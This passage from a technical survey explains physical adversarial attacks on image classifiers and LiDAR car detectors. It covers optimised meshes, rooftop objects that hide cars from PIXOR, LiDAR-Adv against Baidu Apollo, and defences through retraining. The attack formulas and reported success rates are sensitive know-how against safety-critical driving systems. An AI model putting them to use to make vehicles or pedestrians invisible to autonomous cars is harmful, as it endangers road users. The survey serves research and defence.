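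Targeted attacks worked again in two demonstrations where the attacker did not know the original camera and light settings. The researchers estimated the camera position from the object's silhouette, then the lighting from its shading, and varied both estimates slightly at random while optimising the shape. A classifier then labelled an airliner rendered in Mitsuba as a "hammerhead" shark, the label they had chosen, and in another scene a detector missed a chair. This suggests that much of the loss came from tuning the shapes too closely to one set of conditions, although two examples are too few to show how often varying the estimates works.

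All these objects existed only as computer models. Mitsuba is a harder test than the original renderer, but it still reproduces the mesh exactly and gives the surface perfectly even paint. On a real object, manufacturing errors, gloss, dirt or changing light could each affect the image as much as a shading difference of a few percent.

### Earlier attacks on surface angles and lighting

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already compared attacks on different physical properties. They rendered 233 pictures of 3D objects and altered the surface angles, the lighting or the material, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. On the classifier ResNet-34, changing surface angles caused an error in 88% of cases, changing the lighting in 14% and changing the material in 3%. Editing pixels directly succeeded in over 99% of cases and needed only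 about half as large a change to the picture as altering surface angles did. According to the researchers, changing surface angles worked better than changing the lighting because each angle affects one small spot, whereas moving a lamp changes the brightness of many pixels together.

The 88% overstates what a real change of shape can do, because the attack could change the angle at every pixel independently. On a real surface, neighbouring angles have to fit together. If z(x, y) is the height of the surface, p its slope in the x direction and q its slope in the y direction, then

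∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x,

since both sides equal the same second derivative of z. A set of angles that violates this rule belongs to no smooth surface. Xiao and colleagues raised much the same objection, that the method may produce implausible shapes. Moving the vertices of a mesh avoids the problem, because the angles then always come from a surface that exists in the model.

When Zeng and colleagues switched to the realistic renderer Blender, they could change only 14 numbers, which set the object's colour, position and rotation and the lighting. These changes misled ResNet-34 on 6 of 102 pictures and AlexNet, an older classifier, on 14. Editing pixels directly misled ResNet-34 on all 102 and AlexNet on 99. Blender provides no derivatives, so the attack had to estimate them by trial and error, and a better search might have found more cases. The researchers also looked for surface angles, lighting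 and material that would reproduce the pixel-edited pictures. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in most of the others it gave the correct label again.

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) changed lighting and actual mesh shapes using a differentiable renderer they built. They first subdivided the meshes to more than 10,000 vertices. The classifier labelled one altered jaguar a cat from one side and a dog from the other. Shapes optimised against a ResNet also fooled classifiers not used in the optimisation, with success rates from 40% on DenseNet to 71% on SqueezeNet. In another test, they limited how far each point could move. Optimised shapes caused errors more often than random ones under the same limit, which shows that the direction of the displacement matters as well as its size.

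The shapes transferred badly to new views, however. Liu and colleagues took 500 views of an object that the classifier recognised, optimised a shape over some of them and tested it on the rest. The shape fooled the classifier on 0.6% of unseen views after optimisation on one view, and on 3.6% after five. Altered lighting did so on 29.4% and 64.2% respectively, probably because a change in the light affects every visible surface from any direction, while a dent matters only where the camera can see it. The 3.6% is far below the 28% to 67% that Xiao and colleagues reached with five views, even though their attack had to produce one particular wrong label. Their test views came from a limited range of angles close to those used for optimisation, which may explain much of the gap.

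Lighting is hard for an attacker to control outdoors, so its better transfer has limited practical value, but lighting attacks can help with defence. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under patterns of light from a projector and tested three versions of a classifier on the 500 photographs. The ordinary version recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 rendered pictures with random lighting to its training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. Rendered lighting attacks can therefore reveal weaknesses that matter in real photographs, though the study did not photograph any altered shapes.

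### Shape and colour together

Recent work usually optimises shape along with colour. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks car detectors using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as thousands of small, blurred ellipsoids instead of triangles. Each ellipsoid has 14 adjustable numbers, ten for its position, size and rotation and four for its colour and opacity. The attack adjusts these numbers to lower a detector's average confidence over many viewpoints, and it penalises moving the ellipsoids far from their original places.

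In simulation, the detector's average precision on unaltered cars was 87.2 out of 100. It fell to 13.6 when only colour and opacity changed, to 8.0 when only the ten geometric numbers changed, and to 7.4 when everything changed. Geometry seems to contribute most to the attack here, but in a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, geometry had a faster effect while colour matched or exceeded it after longer optimisation. More importantly, each ellipsoid has its own fixed colour, and the 14 numbers include no separate light source, so moving or enlarging ellipsoids rearranges colours in the picture without changing brightness through the cosine rule. We can therefore infer little from the "geometry-only" result about what would happen to a plain car with a few dents.

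Zhang and colleagues built a miniature car whose versions shared the same rigid shell and differed only in their printed wrap. The optimised wraps came from the version of the attack that changes only colour and opacity. In photographs taken indoors and outdoors, by day and by night, these wraps reduced the average precision of four detectors from 84–96 to 18–36, while random patterns reduced it only to 76–88. This is good evidence for a texture attack, but the simulated changes of geometry remain untested on a real object.

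Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, give a clearer comparison of texture and shape. They studied cars seen from above, in pictures where one pixel covers about 12.5 centimetres of ground. Their shape attack computes a single symmetrical pattern of bulges for all cars. Each vertex moves outward from the middle of the car by at most

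PM · W,

where W is the car's width and PM is a number between 0 and 1. They made the attacks with a simple differentiable renderer and tested them again in Blender. The success rate is the number of cars that a detector newly misses, minus those it newly finds, as a share of the cars it found before.

| Alteration | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted texture | 95.8% | 70.0% |
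| Shape only, PM = 0.4 | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Texture of large blocks in five colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Optimised blocks in five colours and shape, PM = 0.2 | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' conclusion that shape-only attacks are less effective than unrestricted textures holds for the simple renderer but not for Blender, where shape-only attacks were more effective. Shape attacks lost 11 points in the more realistic Blender renderer and texture attacks lost 26, possibly because large bulges change the car's outline and depend less on exact colours.

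The bulges are large, however. With PM = 0.4, parts of a car 1.8 metres wide could move outward by up to 72 centimetres, almost six pixels in these pictures. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call such a deformation impractical. Adding a simple colour pattern halved the permitted displacement to 36 centimetres at almost the same success rate, but a driver would still notice a bulge of that size. They included random textures as a control but reported no random deformations of the same size, so detectors trained on ordinary cars may miss almost any car this misshapen. The researchers tested only computer-generated cars.

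Researchers can test smaller changes with 3D printing. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes printable pieces that a person sticks on their face, with both vertex positions and colours optimised. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) optimises both for whole objects, over random viewpoints. Because shape and colour change together, one could not tell from a successful print how much the shape contributed. To separate the two, researchers would need to print the altered and unaltered shapes, paint both the same uniform colour, and photograph them side by side under light from several directions. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, lists their physical plausibility among the priorities for further research.

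## How is a shape computed that a LiDAR detector misses?

LiDAR measures shape directly, so an attacker who changes an object's shape does not have to work through shading and outlines as with a camera. But the attacker still has to account for the laser beams, each of which follows a fixed line and returns a point only where it first meets a surface. Another difficulty is that many detectors sort the points into cells and count them before the neural network runs, and counting removes the gradient that an attack would normally follow.

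### Points that no scan could contain

The earliest attacks on point clouds ignored the beams. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet, a neural network that classifies an object from an unordered list of 3D points. They took 250 computer models from ten classes, including bottles, chairs and aeroplanes, and sampled 1,024 points evenly from the surface of each. They then tried to turn every object into each of the nine other classes by minimising

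f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′),

where x is the original cloud and x′ the altered one. The term f falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, D measures how much the cloud has changed, and λ sets the balance between them.

Xiang and colleagues produced the target class in all 2,250 attacks by shifting existing points slightly, and did the same by adding scattered points near the surface. When they added only compact clusters of points, one cluster succeeded in 78.8% of cases and three clusters in 99.3%.

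The altered clouds mostly failed to fool other networks. Shifted points caused an error of any kind in 3.9% of cases on PointNet++, PointNet's successor, and in 5.5% on a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting values. Three clusters caused errors in 48.3% of cases on the second PointNet, but in only 8.9% on PointNet++. Tiny shifts of individual points therefore seem to exploit details of one trained network.

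In a footnote, Xiang and colleagues concede that how to carry out the scattered-point attack in the real world is "still a question". The difficulty follows from how a scanner samples the world. If the sensor is at the origin and beam i points in the direction r_i, the beam can only return

p_i = t_i · r_i,

where t_i is the distance to the first surface on its path. Someone who edits a file of 1,024 points can change 3,072 numbers. Someone who changes the object can influence at most 1,024 distances, and not independently, because a single surface has to produce all of them. Points cannot move sideways either. Shifting a point by 3 centimetres at a range of 20 metres would mean turning its beam by 0.09 degrees, half the horizontal spacing between beams on the KITTI scanner. A new object also removes points, since it blocks the beams that would have reached whatever stands behind it.

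Researchers still use free point edits to test detectors. The software framework *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) runs such tests by moving, removing and injecting points directly. These tests can show which changes in the data make a detector fail, but not whether any real object would cause those changes.

### From a mesh to a point cloud and back

An attacker optimises the object's shape and lets a simulated scanner produce the points, so that each point lies on one of the scanner's beams. The calculation starts with a mesh, usually a cube or a sphere. The simulator sends beams at the mesh, inserts the resulting points into a recorded street scene and passes the scene to the detector. A loss function measures how confidently the detector still reports the object. The derivative of that loss gives the direction to move each vertex, and the calculation repeats with the altered mesh.

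Cao and colleagues built the first complete version of this in 2019 and called it LiDAR-Adv. If a beam hits the object, their simulator deletes the recorded background point that the object would hide. The beam directions come from a real scan: if p′_i is a recorded point, then

r_i = p′_i / ‖p′_i‖.

The simulated scan thus includes small irregularities of a real sensor that a table of specifications would omit. The method suits a low object on the road, because almost every beam that hits it would otherwise have hit the ground. Beams that go into the sky return nothing, so their directions are not recorded. This matters more for an object on top of a car. In 2020, Tu and colleagues placed their adversarial objects on car roofs and spaced the simulated beams according to the scanner's specifications instead.

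One beam and one triangle are enough to see where the gradient comes from. Let n be the perpendicular to the triangle and v one of its vertices. The beam meets the triangle's plane at the distance

t = (n · v) / (n · r).

If that vertex moves by a small displacement δ, the measured distance changes by approximately

Δt ≈ w · (n · δ) / (n · r),

where w describes how close the beam's hit point is to the vertex. It is 1 at the vertex itself, 1/3 in the middle of the triangle and 0 on the opposite edge.

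If a vertex moves 3 centimetres perpendicular to the triangle and the beam hits the triangle's middle head-on, the measured distance changes by 1 centimetre. If the beam arrives at 60 degrees to the perpendicular, n · r is 0.5 and the distance changes by 2 centimetres. Sliding the vertex within the plane of the triangle does not change the distance. As with shading, an attacker gains most from surfaces tilted steeply away from the sensor.

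The formula holds only while the beam stays on the same triangle. At the edge of the object, a tiny movement can make a beam miss the object and hit a wall many metres behind it. The derivative leaves out such jumps, so this kind of gradient can be used to move existing returns but not to create or remove them. A search that simply tries out shapes does account for the jumps, but it needs many more trials.

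### Counting points without losing the gradient

According to Guesmi and Shafique, a single LiDAR can record millions of points per second, so many detectors summarise the points in cells to save computing time. Apollo's cells are vertical columns of space.

Counting the points in each cell is a problem for the optimisation because the count changes only in whole numbers. If a cell is one unit wide and contains a single point, moving that point from 0.2 to 0.9 leaves the count at one. When the point crosses the border, the count drops to zero and the next cell's count rises by one. The derivative of the count with respect to the point's position is therefore zero inside the cell and undefined at the border. The chain rule multiplies by this zero, so the gradient used to move the vertices is also zero.

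Cao and colleagues replaced the whole-number count with a soft count that divides each point between neighbouring cells. Along one axis, a point at position x adds 1 − x to its own cell's count and x to the next cell's. A point at x = 0.6 adds 0.4 to its own cell and 0.6 to the next, and moving it by 0.1 shifts 0.1 of the count between them. In three dimensions, each point is divided among eight cells. Its share in each cell is the product of its shares along the three axes, and the eight shares add up to one.

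The other features follow from the soft count. If G_p is the soft count at level p of a column and h_p the height of that level, then

mean height = Σ G_p · h_p / Σ G_p,

and this also has a usable derivative. For the feature that records whether a cell contains any points, Cao and colleagues kept the yes-or-no value in the forward calculation and pretended, when computing derivatives, that it equalled the soft count.

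But the soft count is wrong. At x = 0.6, Apollo counts one whole point in the cell where the approximation counts 0.4, and a shape optimised against the approximation may fail against the real program. Cao and colleagues reduced the error by replacing the straight line with a steep curve:

share = ½ − ½ · tanh(20 · (x − 1)).

At x = 0.6, this curve gives a share of practically 1, as it should, but its slope is only about five millionths, so the gradient has almost vanished again except near the border. The paper therefore also describes a mixture of an even steeper curve and a straight line, with one adjustable number to balance accuracy against a usable gradient.

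After the counting, Apollo's network produces several values for each cell, including a confidence score. Another program then groups promising cells into clusters and discards any cluster that has an average confidence of 0.1 or less or contains three points or fewer. To hide an object, LiDAR-Adv lowers the confidence scores where the object stands. Its loss also includes the smoothness penalty from *MeshAdv* and, unlike *MeshAdv*, a second penalty on the distance each vertex moves.

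### LiDAR-Adv against Baidu Apollo

Cao and colleagues tested Apollo 2.0, an early release of the system from the Chinese company Baidu. They started from cubes and evaluated each attack in 45 combinations of position and orientation. An attack succeeded if Apollo did not detect the object.

LiDAR-Adv succeeded in 32 of the 45 cases (71%) for objects with 50-centimetre edges and in 23 of the 45 (51%) for objects with 75-centimetre edges. The larger object has 2.25 times the area facing the scanner, so it returns more than twice as many points at the same distance, which probably makes it harder to hide from the detector.

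For comparison, they ran a black-box search that needs no gradients. It adds random displacements to the vertices, keeps the few meshes that lower the loss most and repeats from those. Out of 45 cases per test, the search succeeded in 28 at 50 centimetres and 16 at 75 centimetres. The gradient method succeeded in four and seven more, but with so few cases those leads could be partly chance. Its clearer advantage was in appearance, as the random search produced visibly rougher objects.

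LiDAR-Adv could also make the detector give an object a chosen wrong label, such as "pedestrian". This worked in 75% of cases across four starting shapes with four target labels each.

A car approaching an object scans it from a new position in every frame. Cao and colleagues therefore optimised one shape for nine positions at once, spread over a square one metre wide, and another for nine angles. Neither the approximate model nor Apollo's own code detected either shape in any listed test, which indicates that the soft count was accurate enough for the purpose. At positions not used in the optimisation, the object escaped detection in 96 of 100 cases within 50 centimetres and in 91 of 100 between 50 centimetres and one metre.

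They then 3D-printed one object at full size, placed it on a road and drove a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E scanner past it. Apollo's LiDAR module, run on the recordings, missed the object in all 36 frames. On a second drive, with a plain box of the same size in the same place, it detected the box in 12 of 18 frames.

The contrast is large, but Apollo also missed the box a third of the time, so it already had trouble with small objects of this kind. Neighbouring frames from one drive are also very similar, so 36 misses are much weaker evidence than 36 misses in independent trials. The surface may also have contributed, because Apollo takes intensity as an input. Comparing shapes alone would require a printed object and a box that reflect the laser equally well. Still, this was an early and rare case of a computed shape escaping detection in scans from a real sensor.

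### An object on the roof that hides the car

The LiDAR-Adv object hides only itself, whereas Tu and colleagues looked for one object that would hide any car carrying it, in any scene. They chose to put it on the roof because an object there doesn't obstruct traffic, other vehicles seldom block it from view, and drivers already carry furniture and sports equipment that way.

They used 6,864 cars from KITTI recordings for the optimisation and another 6,544 for the tests, leaving out cars with fewer than 10 laser points. For each car, they fitted a 3D model to the recorded points, took the model's top 20 centimetres as the roof and placed the object at the roof's centre.

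The object began as a flattened sphere with 162 vertices. Each vertex could move up to 70 centimetres from the centre along either horizontal axis and up to 50 centimetres vertically, so the finished object could be 1.4 metres wide and one metre high. Tu and colleagues enforced these limits by writing each coordinate as a maximum length multiplied by a function whose value is always between 0 and 1, so the optimisation can change its variables freely without making the object too large.

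The starting shape is a large piece of cargo. At 20 metres, it presents an area of about 1.1 square metres to the LiDAR and receives roughly 125 laser points, compared with about 10 for the printed patch considered earlier. At 40 metres it still receives about 30. Because it sits above the car, it blocks few of the beams that would reach the car's body, so the detector misses the car even though most of the car's own points are still in the scan.

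A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one car and keeps the best. Suppressing only the best would let the next one take its place. Tu and colleagues therefore summed over all boxes with a confidence score s above 0.1 and an overlap with the car's true box, measured by IoU, of more than 0.1:

L_adv = Σ −IoU · log(1 − s).

A box with an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84 to this sum if its score is 0.9, but only 0.18 if its score is 0.2. Confident boxes in the right place therefore influence the optimisation most. Averaging over many cars yields a shape that works on cars in general.

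Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for the main comparison so that they could treat all the detectors alike, since some contain steps without usable derivatives. The algorithm keeps a group of candidate shapes, combines the better ones and adds random changes. On a detector where they could also compute gradients, the genetic algorithm performed about as well as the gradient-based method.

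### Results and transfer between detectors

The comparison covered four detectors. PIXOR divides space into small boxes and records only whether each contains a point. A second version of PIXOR records the density of points instead. PointPillar groups the points into vertical columns and summarises each column with a small neural network. PointRCNN works on the individual points. All four ran without intensity data.

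An attack counted as successful if the detector found the car without the object on its roof but missed it with the object there. A car counted as found if the IoU was above 0.7 in bird's-eye view. In the table, the columns show which detector the shape was made for, and the rows show which detector Tu and colleagues tested it on.

| Tested on | Made for PIXOR | Made for PIXOR (density) | Made for PointRCNN | Made for PointPillar |
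|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillar | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

Because an IoU of 0.7 is a strict requirement, some of these successes could be boxes that had merely shifted, but shifted boxes cannot explain all of them. Tu and colleagues also plotted the share of cars that the density version of PIXOR found at a range of IoU thresholds. The optimised object lowered this share considerably, while the undeformed sphere had little effect.

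How well a shape works on another detector depends on which detector it was made for. A shape made for PointPillar hides cars from PIXOR in 54.9% of cases, but a shape made for PIXOR hides them from PointPillar in only 8.2%. Tu and colleagues infer that a detector is harder to fool if it processes individual points before it combines information from different heights. A shape that fools such a detector then often fools an easier one too. The results for PointRCNN fit this explanation loosely, since the shape made for it is about as effective against PIXOR as against PointRCNN itself.

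The same detector can also differ from one training run to the next. Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice with different random starting values. A shape made for the first copy succeeded against that copy in 77.3% of cases and against the second in 53.9%. A shape made for the second copy succeeded against that copy in 72.1% of cases and against the first in 73.5%. An attacker who knows only a detector's design would therefore have a good chance against it, but the success rate would be less predictable.

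The study's best-controlled comparison gave PIXOR the column input of PointPillar and kept the rest of the network and the training procedure the same. This version was considerably more robust than the original, so the difference must come from how the detector summarises the points.

The effect of distance depended on the detector. With PointRCNN, the attack almost never succeeded close to the scanner and became much more effective further away. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car with many points generates more boxes than one adversarial object can suppress. With PIXOR, nearby cars were the easiest to hide when the input was density and the hardest when it was simple occupancy. Tu and colleagues suspect that density gives more precise information close to the scanner, where points are plentiful, but they did not test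 this.

The overall success rate therefore doesn't distinguish between near and distant misses. If the detector misses a car at 60 metres, it may still find it in time to brake, but a miss at 10 metres is an immediate danger. Taking distance into account, PointRCNN's 32.3% is less worrying than it sounds, and the 80.9% for the density version of PIXOR is more worrying.

### Couches, canoes and retraining

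A strange shape on a roof might attract attention, so Tu and colleagues repeated the attack on PIXOR with 3D models of ordinary objects. They could move each vertex by at most 3 centimetres, rotate the object freely and shift it by up to 10 centimetres. A separate classifier still recognised the altered objects at least 92% of the time.

They then tried to repair the detector in two ways. In the first, they retrained PIXOR on scenes with randomly generated solid shapes on car roofs. In the second, adversarial training, they updated a hostile shape alongside the detector, one step at a time, and regularly restarted from a new random shape. The table gives the share of cars that PIXOR lost before and after each repair.

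| Object on the roof | Unaltered object | Optimised object | Optimised, after training with random shapes | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
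| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Even without optimisation, PIXOR missed between 14% and 27% of the cars it had previously detected, which is a safety problem with no attacker involved. Optimisation caused it to miss many more cars with the couch but only moderately more with the chair and the bicycle, perhaps because thin legs and frames reflect few beams and leave little surface to reshape.

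The optimised couch could also stand at a different angle and in a slightly different place, so the 3-centimetre dents alone do not account for the rise from 23.3% to 68.6%. A couch turned sideways has a quite different outline from the scanner's position. Tu and colleagues did not report results for rotation without deformation, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

Retraining worked well. For the free shape, a new object was computed against each retrained detector, so the lower rates are not merely due to testing an object designed for the original detector. Ordinary performance hardly changed. PIXOR's average precision on the standard KITTI test was 74.4 before retraining, 74.9 after training with random shapes and 74.0 after adversarial training.

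Random shapes achieved most of the improvement. They contained no information about any particular attack, but they exposed PIXOR to cars with something on the roof. Much of the original weakness therefore probably came from having too few loaded cars in the training data. The repair has been shown only for PIXOR and only for objects placed where the training shapes had been. A detector trained on roof cargo might still fail with an object on the bonnet or beside the car. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses defences fast enough for a moving vehicle.

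Tu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could 3D-print their object, but they did not print it. All their results come from simulated laser points inserted into KITTI recordings. According to *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against cameras and LiDAR together, simulated returns can differ substantially from real ones because of factors such as beam patterns, noise that grows with distance, and occlusion.

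### Newer detectors and later physical tests

Both studies tested systems that are now old, Apollo 2.0 and PIXOR, so their figures of 71% and 77.3% don't measure how vulnerable a current car is. Researchers still use their method, however. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the rooftop attack in 2025 for PointPillar, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND, and Li and colleagues tested *OBJVanish* on PointRCNN, IA-SSD, SAFDNet, VoxelNeXt, HEDNet and PDV.

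*OBJVanish* searches through descriptions of a person carrying things, such as "holding an umbrella on the head", instead of moving vertices. A generative model turns each description into a 3D figure, a simulated scanner inserts the figure into a scene, and the search uses the detector's confidence to guide the choice of words. Because the props are ordinary objects, people can reproduce the result without printing anything.

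In outdoor tests with a 128-beam scanner on a stationary car, the six detectors missed a person carrying the chosen objects towards the car in 82% to 91% of cases. A miss meant no box or one with an IoU below 0.1, so a slightly displaced box did not count as a miss. The main results do not include a baseline detection rate for participants who carried nothing.

Li and colleagues also re-implemented the method of Tu and colleagues and report a success rate of 79.3% on PointRCNN in simulation, compared with 32.3% in the original study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the new tests used a different simulator and a different definition of success, and *OBJVanish* targets pedestrians, who return far fewer points than cars.

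*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of older and newer designs. The researchers edited points directly and measured the percentage drop in average precision for cars on nuScenes.

| Detector | Input | Points shifted | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | small boxes | 65.5% | 3.9% |
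| FocalFormer3D | small boxes | 38.9% | 7.8% |
| PillarNeSt | columns | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| PointPillars | columns | 10.0% | 85.4% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors, here FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt, are about as vulnerable as older ones. The type of input again makes a large difference, but detectors with column input are now the most vulnerable to added points. In the roof experiments, where the object also mostly added points, column input made PIXOR more robust. The results probably differ because free edits can put points anywhere, including where no scanner beam could produce them, though the detectors in this table also differ in more than their input. A black-box attack in the same study had almost no effect, with drops typically below 2.6%.

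Physical tests have become somewhat more common. *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds adversarial objects in simpler forms that are easier to make accurately, and reports an average success rate of 71.4% with real objects over 12 metres of motion.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a full-size prototype that works differently. The attack targets vehicles that share their detections, and it needs an object that one vehicle detects and another does not. The prototype is two car-sized side panels with open space between them. From the side, a real LiDAR recorded a dense outline and PointPillars reported a vehicle. From behind, the beams passed through the gap, so the LiDAR recorded almost no points and PointPillars reported nothing. Retraining the detector would probably not help much with the rear view, since the scan contains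 so little of the object.

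## Does the exact shape matter, or will any object do?

An optimised object on a car's roof could make a detector miss the car because its shape was computed to mislead the detector, or because it is a large object in a place where the training data rarely contain anything. PIXOR missed up to 27% of cars with ordinary, unoptimised objects on their roofs, so the computed shape cannot be the whole explanation. Measuring how much the shape adds requires a comparison with an unoptimised object of similar size in the same place.

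### A plain sphere as a control

Cheng and colleagues made this comparison on five detectors trained on KITTI. They rebuilt the rooftop attack of Tu and colleagues, developed their own versions, and tested the unoptimised starting shape, a flattened sphere 1.4 metres wide and one metre high.

Their attack success rate is not the share of cars hidden. It is the relative loss of average precision,

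ASR = (p_o − p_a) / p_o,

where p_o is the detector's score without the object and p_a its score with the object on the roofs. PointPillar, for example, scored 77.6 out of 100 without an object and about 57.2 with the sphere, a loss of 26.3%. Average precision also falls when a detector draws its boxes badly or reports cars that aren't there, so a loss of 26% does not mean that 26% of the cars disappeared.

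Cheng and colleagues computed the loss for both 3D boxes and their outlines in bird's-eye view, using an IoU threshold of 0.7. The 3D losses are always larger. One likely reason is that only the 3D IoU takes height into account. If a detector takes the object for part of the car and draws a box 70 centimetres too tall around a car 1.5 metres high, the 3D IoU is at best 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68, which counts as a miss. The same box can be perfect in bird's-eye view. The bird's-eye result is probably more relevant for a following car that has to brake.

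They also compared three kinds of loss, the quantity that the optimisation lowers. A mislocalisation loss pushes the predicted boxes away from the car, a misrecognition loss lowers the confidence of boxes in the right place, and a combined loss does both. In bird's-eye view, misrecognition losses cut PointPillar's precision by 23% to 26%, while the other two kinds cut it by 16% to 18%. Voxel R-CNN's precision fell by about 15% with all three kinds.

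For the main comparison, they chose two misrecognition losses:

Σ IoU · σ(s) and Σ IoU · s.

Here s is the detector's raw score, or logit, and σ converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. The slope of σ is σ · (1 − σ), which is only about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, so the first loss has a small gradient when the confidence is close to 1. Using the raw score avoids this, but the results were much the same. The table shows the drop in precision on KITTI, first for 3D boxes and then in bird's-eye view.

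| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu and colleagues' method | Optimised on confidence | Optimised on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 26.3% / 7.1% | 36.3% / 12.2% | 44.0% / 23.3% | 44.3% / 23.6% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% / 10.2% | 22.4% / 15.5% | 35.2% / 23.9% | 37.3% / 26.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% / 6.5% | 7.0% / 2.3% | 32.0% / 14.0% | 30.7% / 8.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% / 1.2% | 21.5% / 13.1% | 29.8% / 15.0% | 29.8% / 15.0% |
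| SECOND | 9.6% / 1.3% | 12.7% / 3.3% | 17.5% / 7.8% | 17.2% / 7.8% |

The new shapes beat the sphere on every detector, but the sphere still causes 37% to 67% of the loss in 3D detection that the best shape causes. In bird's-eye view its share is smaller, from 8% on Voxel R-CNN to 47% on PV-RCNN. Much of the sphere's effect may therefore come from the detector predicting boxes of the wrong height, while optimising the shape does more to make the detector miss the car entirely.

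On PV-RCNN, the earlier method did worse than the sphere it started from. PV-RCNN first proposes boxes, then refines and rescores them. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier attacks usually targeted the first stage. Lowering the scores from that stage does not necessarily lower the final ones. This might explain why the optimisation gained nothing, but not why it removed two thirds of the sphere's effect. Perhaps the deformation happened to make the object less disruptive to the second stage.

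The sphere is a useful but imperfect control. It is a single, very regular shape, and a randomly dented object of the same size might do more or less harm. Larger starting shapes also worked better, and objects that covered more area seen from above transferred better to other detectors. Some of the advantage of an optimised shape could therefore come from covering more area, which any large flat piece of cargo would also do.

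Transfer between detectors also indicates how much the exact shape matters. Shapes optimised on Voxel R-CNN reduced PointPillar's 3D precision by about 24% and PointRCNN's by about 16%, almost the same as the sphere did. An attacker with access only to Voxel R-CNN would therefore have gained almost nothing against these two detectors by optimising the shape. But the best shape optimised on PointRCNN reduced PointPillar's precision by 57.3%, more than the shapes optimised on PointPillar itself, so some optimised shapes do transfer.

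### The same shapes in a simulator

Cheng and colleagues then tested their KITTI-optimised shapes on scans from the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives the 3D losses for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu and colleagues' method | Optimised on confidence | Optimised on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 48.3% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 41.2% | 27.9% | 38.7% | 40.5% |
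| Voxel R-CNN | 32.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| SECOND | 47.0% | 41.3% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

Against three of the four detectors, the plain sphere did as much damage as the best optimised shape, or slightly more. For these detectors, the benefit of optimisation on KITTI did not carry over to CARLA, but the effect of having a large object on the roof did. Nobody optimised these shapes on CARLA scans, so the result doesn't show that optimisation is useless against these detectors.

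The losses are also much larger than on KITTI. SECOND lost 9.6% to the sphere on KITTI's real recordings and 47.0% in the CARLA simulator. The detectors had learned from real scans, so CARLA's cars were already somewhat unfamiliar to them even without an added object. The scoring also contributes to the larger losses. The CARLA data came without boxes around the cars, so Cheng and colleagues treated each detector's own boxes from the unaltered scans as correct if they overlapped enough with points belonging to cars. Any shift from the detector's earlier box therefore counts as damage, even if that box was wrong.

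The optimised shapes did keep an advantage on PointRCNN and PointPillar. Averaged over four simulated driving situations, such as following a car or having one cut in ahead, PointPillar's average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.59 without an object, 0.51 with the sphere and 0.34 with either optimised shape. With random noise added to the scans, these values were 0.66, 0.36 and about 0.22. Optimisation clearly helps, but in the noisy scans the sphere alone produced about two thirds of the drop seen with the optimised shapes.

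In their physical test, Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one object, put it on a small car and scanned the car with a real LiDAR. They report that the attack from their simulation also worked in this test, but they give no detection rates and did not try a plain sphere on the same car. They left physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of a standard set-up. In 2019, Cao and colleagues did drive past a plain box for comparison, but they tested only one printed object, and their detector often missed the box too.

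### Places where any object will do

The object's position may matter more than its shape. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) allowed any shape and searched for "adversarial locations", places near a car where any object that reflects the laser makes the detector less confident that the car is there.

They represented an object of unknown shape by a small random cluster of laser points. Let X be a set of places and L(X) the highest confidence of any box overlapping the car after a cluster appears at each of them. The task is then

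minimise |X|, subject to L(X) < C,

where |X| is the number of places and C is the confidence below which the detector discards a box. The search needs only the detector's output, so it is a black-box attack.

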